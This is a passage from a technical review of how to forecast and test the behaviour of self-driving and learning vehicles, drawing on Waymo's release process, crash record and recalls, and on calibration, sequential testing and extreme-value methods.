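This makes the trial's main result ambiguous. The safe controller's share fell over time, which the paper attributes to the policy becoming safer and more capable, but the share can also fall because $p$ has risen. In simulations where the safe controller pulled the cart away from its target, $p$ did rise, and the system relied less on that controller at the same distance from the edge. An engineer using the intervention rate as a warning sign should therefore also record the margin and $p$.

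The type of safeguard also affects what the policy learns. The simulations compared AutoSafe with an ordinary monitor that switches abruptly to the safe controller. When the monitor takes over, the learner's action has no effect, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. With the target away from the centre, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. A forecaster who simulates the learning without the monitor, or with a different one, may therefore predict the wrong policy.

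In simulations of four tasks, each run with five random seeds, AutoSafe caused no safety violations. The abrupt monitor averaged 50 violations on a simulated four-rotor drone. The physical trial had three runs. Even if all three stayed within the safety limits, the chance of a violation in another run could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The safe region also comes from a model of the cart's motion. Road vehicles constantly encounter disturbances and moving obstacles, either of which the paper acknowledges may require a different region.

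Remote training lets developers check each update before the vehicle uses it. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with such a check, intended for US Navy software that tracks aircraft on carrier decks. The system keeps one set of weights in reserve while it trains another. The new weights replace the reserve set only if they pass performance and safety tests and, if required, a human supervisor approves.

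The design also includes a behaviour forecast. A "predictor" generates data the system is likely to meet in future and simulates how all its parts would perform. A "certifier" then estimates when the system might fail within a stated horizon, and how likely this is. This is close to what a learning vehicle would need, but Goodman and colleagues left tests of the predictor and certifier for later work. They have tested only the monitoring and retraining, on small images of rotated digits. Retraining kept up with slow changes in the images but made little difference when they changed quickly.

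## Records of driverless fleets in public service

Experiments with learning vehicles have lasted hours or days, whereas driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic while their software changed many times. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US market.

### How a robotaxi's policy changes

Waymo's cars receive new driving policies in software releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company approves each release for a fixed configuration of hardware and software, and for a stated use in stated places. A car that changed its own policy between reviews would no longer be running the approved configuration, although the paper doesn't explicitly say that cars learn nothing on the road. In its recall filings, Waymo also identifies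 faulty software by release date and notes that its cars receive the latest release.

The record therefore covers cars that run already trained policies with frequent updates, and it is only indirect evidence about cars that keep learning as they drive. Thousands of Waymo cars share a few known policies, so engineers can pool data from all the cars running the same policy, which they could not do if each car learned separately.

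Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria, one of which is a behaviour forecast. Engineers predict the release's collision rate per million miles at each level of severity, then compare it with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. The prediction combines real collisions with near misses, including simulations of how events could have turned out differently. Another test puts the release in conflicts that other road users start and compares its response with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Further criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that hold up traffic.

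Some of the data come from older releases that Waymo considers still relevant, but Favarò and colleagues give no formula for how many old miles count after an update. They acknowledge that different kinds of data give different degrees of confidence in the prediction. They also believe that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number, so a Safety Board weighs the twelve results together. They don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how bad a forecast would have to be to stop a release.

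Waymo also installs an approved release in phases, caps the fleet's mileage, divides the miles among cities and checks whether the cars perform as predicted. The cap limits the harm from a bad forecast. If a release turned out to cause three injury crashes per million miles, for example, a cap of 1 million miles would hold the expected number to three.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved was injured, whoever was at fault.

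| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the driverless miles but 54% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. If Waymo moved some of its driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the overall reduction in crashes would shrink even if the cars drove as before.

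The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction doesn't apply to freeway driving.

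Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson model, which assumes that crashes occur independently at a constant rate. For 182 crashes, the interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, so chance can't explain the gap with human drivers. But the calculation treats all 271 million miles as if one policy had driven them, so the result is strong evidence that the fleet has been safer on average but weaker evidence about the next release.

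The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of its total. An update that changed how the cars brake could therefore affect the overall rate more than one that improved their turns.

Outside analyses mostly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than for human drivers. This doesn't contradict Waymo's figure for Austin, which covers only injury crashes and includes later years. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that worked with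 Waymo, found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over about 25 million miles.

Raw crash counts can be misleading. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles fell.

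### School buses

Many of the behaviours that worried officials in 2025 and 2026 caused no crash, so they did not affect the injury rate. The best documented is passing stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not changed, so a test of it alone might not have revealed the problem.

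On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. The same month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation in response to a media report, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Austin's school district documented 19 cases. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that their cars were passing buses more often, and they traced the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

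The August release may not explain every violation. Schools in Atlanta reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so some may have happened before the release. The release also came around the start of the school year, when the cars began to meet many more school buses. Outsiders who know only the number of violations cannot separate the two effects, though Waymo can if it has logged every encounter with a bus.

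The violations continued after the fix. On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

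At least one later case had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A forecast for this fleet therefore has to include mistakes by remote staff as well as by the driving policy, and a software update may change how often the cars request help.

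### Flooded roads and freeway closures

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted its service the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall for this problem, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for years before a car met the conditions that exposed it.

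The restrictions narrowed the operational design domain but left the driving policy unchanged while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Cars still entered flooded streets, so Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The freeway failures came after Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Before the launch, one of its software directors had mentioned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo had therefore recognised the general hazard, but it could not infer from this how often its cars would mishandle a closure.

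In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated them in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

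The 13 events in April and May happened on three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that share a policy are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure. These events may therefore provide little more information about how often closures cause trouble than three independent observations would. A Poisson interval that treats all 13 as independent would be much too narrow.

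*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of Waymo's next recall by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that the problem returned when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on 5 November and one that tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless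 freeway rides in other states, though it continued testing with people behind the wheel. It filed a recall on 19 November while still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo filed a second recall that day, over a fault that had led to a crash. In May, a car had stopped when a police officer signalled at an intersection. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo completed a software update for the fault on 6 November.

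### Emergency crews

Baron noted that Waymo's cars had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco before the company's freeway service began. In March 2026, a bystander in Austin filmed a Waymo car in the path of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove the car away. The head of the city's ambulance service said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that the delay had not affected any patient, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*.

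By July, NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and was demanding a solution from manufacturers, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. It happened again on 14 September, when a guest at an Austin hotel filmed an empty Waymo car blocking a fire engine outside, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. If a driverless car delayed an ambulance and a patient died as a result, the death could be missing from all crash statistics.

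Waymo's release criteria cover traffic rules and cars that hold up traffic. The company doesn't publish its targets or predictions, so outsiders can't tell whether these failures were more frequent than it had forecast, or whether it expected about this many and accepted the risk.

### How soon a worse release would show

Even a release that causes more injuries can be hard to detect from crash counts. Suppose the fleet normally has one injury crash per million miles. Over 5 million miles on a new release, it should have about five. If crashes are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ crashes when $m$ are expected is

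$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

An alarm that sounds at ten or more crashes has a 3% chance of sounding falsely. If the new release has doubled the crash rate, the expected number of crashes is ten, and the alarm sounds only about 54% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad releases but also cause more false alarms.

| Miles on the new release | Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Doubled crash rate detected |
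|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 crashes | 3% | 54% |
| 10 million | 17 crashes | 3% | 78% |
| 20 million | 29 crashes | 3% | 97% |

In 2026, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the whole fleet would need up to five weeks to cover 20 million miles with a new release, and longer if Waymo installed the release in phases. By then, the next release might have replaced it. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the crash rate rose by half, the alarm would sound only about 60% of the time after 20 million miles.

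A safer fleet also makes the test weaker, because it has fewer crashes to count. At Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 3.4 would be expected in 5 million miles. An alarm set at eight crashes would have a 2% false-alarm rate and would detect a doubling of the crash rate only 36% of the time. Serious-injury crashes are far too rare for this test, since Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles.

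The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of releases. If each monthly release has a 3% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts engineers to look more closely, but it would be expensive if every alarm grounded the fleet.

Counting a specific behaviour can work much better than counting injury crashes. Suppose cars normally make a certain mistake once in 10 million miles, and a new release makes it ten times as common. Over 5 million miles, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 5. An alarm that goes off at three mistakes then has a 1.4% false-alarm rate and detects the change 88% of the time. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in a similar way, by noticing that one kind of event had become more frequent. The fault caused no injury crashes, so an alarm based on them would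 have missed it.

The difficulty is knowing which behaviours to count. If engineers tracked 100 behaviours, they could expect one or two false alarms with every release and would still miss any behaviour not on the list.

### Gaps in the public data

Waymo's downloadable data link each crash to the report the company filed with NHTSA and give the miles driven in each city and in smaller areas within it, so other researchers can check the 82% figure. But the data are much less useful for forecasting how the next release will behave.

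The first problem is that the published miles are not divided by software release, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for each release. The recalls identify a few release dates, such as 7 November 2024 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), but the date of a crash does not always show which release the car was running. While Waymo was installing the school-bus fix in November 2025, some cars had the new software and others still had the old.

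A release that raises the crash rate is harder to detect from fleet totals alone. In an invented example, half the fleet gets a release that doubles the injury-crash rate from one to two per million miles, and the fleet then drives 5 million miles. An outsider who sees only the total would expect five crashes, while the true expected number is 7.5. An alarm set at ten crashes would detect the change 22% of the time. Someone who could see the 2.5 million miles on the new release separately could set the alarm at six and detect the change 38% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4%.

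The published areas show where the cars drove, but the records also lack the number of miles driven in rain, at night or near roadworks. Popov's method needs those figures to separate a change in the policy from a change in the operational profile. For rare situations, an analyst needs the number of encounters. Nineteen passed school buses would be 19% of encounters if the cars had met 100 stopped buses, but 0.019% if they had met 100,000.

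The third gap is near misses, which are more common than crashes and so could reveal a bad release sooner. Waymo uses them in its own forecasts, but its public crash data do not include them. None of the 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hit anything, so a model fitted only to crash reports would leave out all of them. The crash data do include many trivial contacts, which add to the count but may reveal little about the risk of injury. In 41% of the reported crashes that involved only vehicles, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

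## How forecasts are tested against later behaviour

Judging a behaviour forecast requires a prediction fixed in advance and a record of what the vehicle then did. Waymo checks its predicted collision rates once a release is in service, but it doesn't publish the predictions.

### Fixing the forecast in advance

The forecaster first writes down a measurable quantity, such as hard-braking events per 1,000 miles, and gives a range or a full distribution for it. The forecast also needs a horizon, an operational design domain and a statement of how the policy may change over that period, for example "three months, with up to twelve updates of the current kind". The vehicle then learns and operates as usual, and the forecaster compares the outcome with the forecast. Nobody may change the definitions afterwards, because almost any forecast will pass if the forecaster can redefine hard braking after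 seeing the data.

Waiting three months for each result is slow, so forecasters also *back-test*. They take an old record, hide everything after a certain date, fit the model to the rest and forecast the hidden part, then repeat from later dates. Back-testing gives weaker evidence, because the people who built the model usually know what happened. For a learning vehicle, it requires the policy, the training data and the update program as they stood on each date, so the developer must have archived them all.

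Some quantities are hard to check even afterwards. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) considers controllers that keep relearning how a vehicle moves. The error in the learned model depends on how fast the vehicle's state is changing, but the sensors measure only the state. Forecasts of something the sensors record, such as the vehicle's position two seconds later, are easier to score.

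### Calibration, sharpness and scores

A forecast is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Coverage tests this for a single range, and a fuller test uses the whole distribution. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $y$ is the outcome, the values of $F(y)$ from many calibrated forecasts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a histogram of these values, a slope indicates bias, and a hump in the middle indicates that the forecasts are too spread out (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*).

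*Sharpness* is how narrow a forecast is, whatever the outcome. A forecast can be calibrated but too wide to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicted where road users would go in nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, by assuming constant velocity. The ranges met their 90% target, but they were circles with a radius of about 24 m, so a car that had to avoid them all could hardly move in traffic.

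A *proper scoring rule* combines calibration and sharpness in one number. If lower scores are better, a rule $S$ is proper when no forecast $F$ can beat the true distribution $G$ on average:

$$E_{G}[S(G,Y)] \le E_{G}[S(F,Y)]$$

The forecaster then has no incentive to exaggerate or hedge. For a 90% range from $L$ to $U$, one such rule adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The table applies this rule to the time-gap car from the section on learning as a random process. That car's gap settles around 1.6 s with a standard deviation of 0.064 s.

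| Forecast range for the gap | Coverage | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.0 s | Practically 100% | 2.50 |
| 1.49 to 1.71 s | 90% | 0.26 |
| 1.55 to 1.65 s | 59% | 0.40 |

The widest range always contains the observed gap but gets by far the worst score. It also includes gaps well below the 1.4 s safety limit, so it can't help anyone decide whether the car is safe.

The overconfident range scores much better than the very wide one, even though the outcome falls outside it 41% of the time. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) checks calibration separately because a forecaster can improve a score by making forecasts sharper but less well calibrated.

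### What 200 forecasts can show

Suppose a forecaster issues 200 forecasts with 90% ranges. If the ranges are right and the misses are independent, about 20 outcomes should fall outside, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2$$

If a calibrated model gives 90% ranges for 200 independent outcomes, about 20 outcomes should fall outside their ranges, and anything from 12 to 28 misses is unremarkable. The model would produce 35 or more misses in only about one in 1,300 such trials, so 35 misses are strong evidence that a model is not calibrated. Mild overconfidence is harder to detect, because a model whose ranges really cover 85% of outcomes still has about a 40% chance of 28 or fewer misses.

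The same 200 forecasts provide almost no evidence about rare events. Suppose the model gives each forecast period a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash. The chance of seeing no crash in 200 periods is 98% if the model is right and 82% if the true risk is ten times higher. By the $3/p$ rule, 200 periods without a crash exclude only risks above about 1.5% per period, which is 150 times the model's figure. Good coverage of ordinary outcomes also gives little information about the tails of the distribution.

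Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage in some conditions. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, simulated a research car that can steer each wheel separately and that reconfigures its controller when an actuator weakens or fails. They ran 33,300 simulations on road shapes measured in the German city of Braunschweig and predicted a range for how far the car would stray sideways from its planned path. Across 4,000 test runs, coverage was 90.8% against a target of 90%, but it was 94.3% on gentler curves and 84.8% on sharper ones. Calibrating the two groups separately brought both to just under 91%. If the car moved to an area of mostly sharp curves, the original ranges would miss about 15% of the time, even though its controller had not changed.

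### Overlapping forecasts and refitted models

A forecaster who issues a three-month forecast every week has 13 forecasts running at once, and a single bad month can make many of them miss. Collecting 200 such forecasts takes about four years, which contain only about 15 separate three-month periods. If the correlation between misses falls steadily to zero over 13 weeks, the standard deviation of the number of misses rises from 4 to about 15. The 35 misses are then only one standard deviation above the expected 20.

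The forecaster will also refit the model as the policy changes, so the 200 forecasts may come from dozens of versions. Their coverage measures how well the whole procedure of refitting and forecasting has worked. The latest version may be better or worse than the average.

One way to keep up with a changing policy is *adaptive conformal inference*, which *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes. It widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit:

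$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the current range, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\lambda$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With a target of 10% and $\lambda = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.055, and nine hits bring it back. Long-run coverage approaches the target even if the data are not exchangeable.

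Average coverage over a long run can hide a dangerous period. If ten forecasts in a row miss after an update and the next 90 are correct, coverage is still 90%. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) therefore also measured coverage over a moving window of 250 steps. In one simulated setting, four existing approaches had overall coverage of 91% to 96% but did not reliably stay near the 90% target after sudden shifts. The paper's own method, which also corrects its past predictions, stayed close to the target with narrower ranges.

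When an outcome falls well outside its forecast range, the cause may be the policy, the surroundings or the forecasting model. Suppose hard braking doubles after an update. Engineers can replay recorded scenes through the old and new policies to see whether the new one brakes more. They can also compare recent roads, weather and traffic with the operational profile in the forecast. If the new policy's braking and the conditions are both as expected, the forecasting model is probably wrong. The causes can overlap, though, because a new policy may choose different routes or make other drivers react differently. *WATCH* (2025), which develops monitoring for machine-learning systems in general, treats finding the root cause as part of monitoring, along with adapting to mild shifts and raising an alarm on harmful ones.

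### Tests that allow repeated checking

Developers usually look at results as they arrive, which invalidates ordinary statistical tests. An engineer who applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in will wrongly reject a good forecast about 19% of the time. Extending a failed road test causes the opposite error. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the extension gives a substandard vehicle another opportunity to pass by chance.

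Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve the problem with *e-values*, which work like a bet against the forecaster. The bettor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by a factor after each outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the factor must average no more than one, so the bettor can't expect to make money. For a 90% range, the factor could be 2 after a miss and 8/9 after a hit, since

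$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. With 35 misses in 200 independent forecasts, the money ends at about 125, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. With 20 misses, it ends below 0.001. If true coverage dropped to 80%, the money would typically take about 70 forecasts to reach 20. This bet can't detect ranges that are too wide. Detecting those would need a bet that pays off on hits.

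Testing overlapping forecasts requires more evidence. Grob and colleagues divide forecasts made $h$ steps ahead into $h$ interleaved series, average the results across the series and multiply the threshold by $e\ln h$. For 13-week forecasts issued weekly, the threshold rises from 20 to about 140. If the 35 misses are spread evenly among the 13 series, the average ends at only about 1.5.

Sequential tests can also show when a model failed. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Forecasts from one family of complex models were overconfident, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in euro-area inflation. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change, were generally well calibrated. Tests on the whole period often missed these failures, partly because errors in opposite directions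 can cancel out. Similarly, a model that predicts too much hard braking in summer and too little in winter can look calibrated over a full year.

Wald's sequential test, an older method, compares two specified failure rates and stops when the data support one strongly enough. Betschinske and colleagues point out that both rates must be at least as strict as the acceptable limit. Otherwise, the test may pass too many unacceptable vehicles, a flaw they identify in one published proposal for using it to validate vehicle safety. The test also rarely reduces the minimum distance a vehicle must drive. With a 1% limit on wrongly passing a bad vehicle, it needs fewer miles than a failure-free test only if it would fail more than 92% of vehicles good enough to meet the stricter rate. Its main advantage is that a developer can continue after a failure instead of starting again.

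A common type of change detector ranks each new forecast error among all previous ones and raises an alarm when the new errors are unusually large. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes that errors from after a shift gradually enter the comparison group and come to look normal. For example, if 100 old errors are all smaller than any error after an update, the first new error is the largest of 101, but after 100 new errors, a typical one is only in the top quarter. Comparing new errors with a fixed set of old ones avoids this problem. For a learning vehicle, this means keeping a frozen copy of the forecasting model alongside the refitted one, since refitting can also hide a gradual decline.

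### From near misses to crashes

None of these tests can check a forecast of very rare crashes directly. *Extreme-value theory* estimates such crashes from near misses, which are much more common. An analyst first chooses a measure of closeness, often the *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. The analyst then keeps the events below a threshold $u$ and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to how far below it they fall. The share of these near misses expected to reach zero, meaning a crash, is

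$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the spread and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. Multiplying $R$ by the number of near misses per year gives the expected number of crashes. The table uses invented values of $u = 1.5$ s, $\sigma = 0.4$ s and 10,000 near misses a year.

| Tail shape $\xi$ | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 91 |
| −0.20 | 10 |
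| −0.25 | 0.15 |
| −0.27 | 0 |

If an analyst fitted the curve to 300 near misses and estimated $\xi$ as −0.20, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.09, a range that includes the values of $\xi$ in every row but the first. The method needs much less driving than counting crashes does, but its estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extrapolating from near misses to crashes also assumes the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. This requires crashes to be more severe versions of the recorded near misses. That is plausible for late braking, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may crash without any similar near misses beforehand. A runtime monitor that brakes when a collision is one second away can also violate the assumption, because it removes most of the events closer than that.

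Some studies have compared the resulting estimates with real crashes. Betschinske and colleagues describe work in which estimates from recorded driving agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than conventional tests. However, their accuracy depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared predicted crash rates with police records at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of human traffic at each junction with a learned driver model and used the near misses to predict crashes per year. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell inside the 95% intervals around the recorded rates. When they pooled the five hours, only three did. Predictions based on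 simulated crashes failed at every junction. At one junction, 27 crashes in five simulated hours implied about 47,000 a year, while the actual rate was fewer than three a year.

The agreement at all five junctions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the police had recorded only 17 crashes there in three years and the intervals were therefore very wide. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals, though with a larger average error. The agreement is also harder to interpret because the study's formula scales the tail probability by hours of observation and has no factor for the number of near misses. A standard rule-based driver model produced no usable predictions, because its times to collision had an irregular distribution with several peaks.

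Data from autonomous vehicles have so far allowed a more limited check. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme-value model to near misses recorded by Waymo cars' sensors and tested it on near misses left out of the fitting. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. The error at the severe end is worrying because analysts extrapolate from the most severe near misses to crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews later work that used vehicle sensor data to estimate crash risk along whole road corridors, but that work measures how dangerous the roads are and does not forecast how a policy will change.

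*Managing Uncertainty in the Design of Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, a project summary on the website of the CPS-VO research network, describes a US project that ran from 2013 to 2016. The researchers planned to use extreme-value theory to introduce new aviation systems with restricted capabilities, then relax the restrictions as data from service accumulated. For a learning system, the data would also have to show that the tail of the distribution had not changed since the last update.

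### Tests on real vehicles

No published study appears to have forecast the behaviour of a real car or aircraft that kept learning, then reported how often its later behaviour fell within the forecast ranges. The F-15 trials come close, but they provide only one comparison, in which pitch damping fell outside the forecast range. *ARCADE* (2025) reports flights of a real four-rotor drone that updated its model of its own motion and dropped a load in mid-flight. That model predicted the motion more accurately than the alternatives for every load tested, but low average error doesn't show whether a stated range would have contained the outcome.

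Other studies report coverage for recorded traffic. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated its 90% ranges on slow vehicles in nuScenes and got 89.7% coverage on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on fast ones. The ranges for fast vehicles were miscalibrated, and a car that relied on them would leave more room than it needed, though the paper treats the result as a success because coverage did not fall. *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) checked its model of human drivers on 114 recorded right turns. Between 98% and 100% of the paths stayed almost entirely within the predicted regions, depending on how far ahead the model predicted.

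| What the study predicted | Data | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users' positions, assuming constant velocity | Recorded traffic | 90% | At least 90%, with a radius of about 24 m |
| Road users' positions, with ranges set on slow traffic | Recorded traffic | 90% | 89.7% for slow traffic, 99.8% for fast |
| Sideways error of a self-adapting car | Simulation | 90% | 94.3% on gentler curves, 84.8% on sharper ones |
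| A pedestrian's path after policy updates, without widening the range | Simulation | 90% | Near zero at first, then recovering |

The studies that used real data predicted human traffic, and those with a changing vehicle used simulation. The last row is from the car-and-pedestrian experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their predictor will be reliable on real roads without testing it there.

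Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose something closer to a behaviour forecast. They fit a trend to a trained agent's past scores and extend it over the next 100 episodes with a 99% range, because they judged that 95% ranges from this method might be too narrow. They demonstrated the method on video games and simulated teams, using agents that had finished training.

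A test on small drones seems feasible. If 20 drones learned separately and a forecaster issued ten consecutive one-week forecasts for each, the trial would produce 200 comparisons between forecast and actual behaviour in ten weeks. The drones would need to fly in different places, because shared weather would make the forecast errors correlated.

### Behaviours nobody thought to measure

A model can pass all these tests and still omit the behaviour that causes the next accident, because forecasters can score only what someone decided to measure. A perfectly calibrated forecast of Waymo's injury crashes in autumn 2025 would not have covered school buses. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe driving scenarios in a way that covers every real-world influence. Collecting more data may not help if the collection method can't capture the missing influences.

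Open-ended incident review can find some of the behaviour that counting events from a fixed list would miss. Reviewers read complaints, police reports, requests for remote help and a random sample of uneventful journeys, and create new categories as they go. Outside sources, which in the school-bus case included a television station and a school district, are valuable because they don't depend on what the developer chose to log. The review will still miss behaviour that nobody notices or reports.

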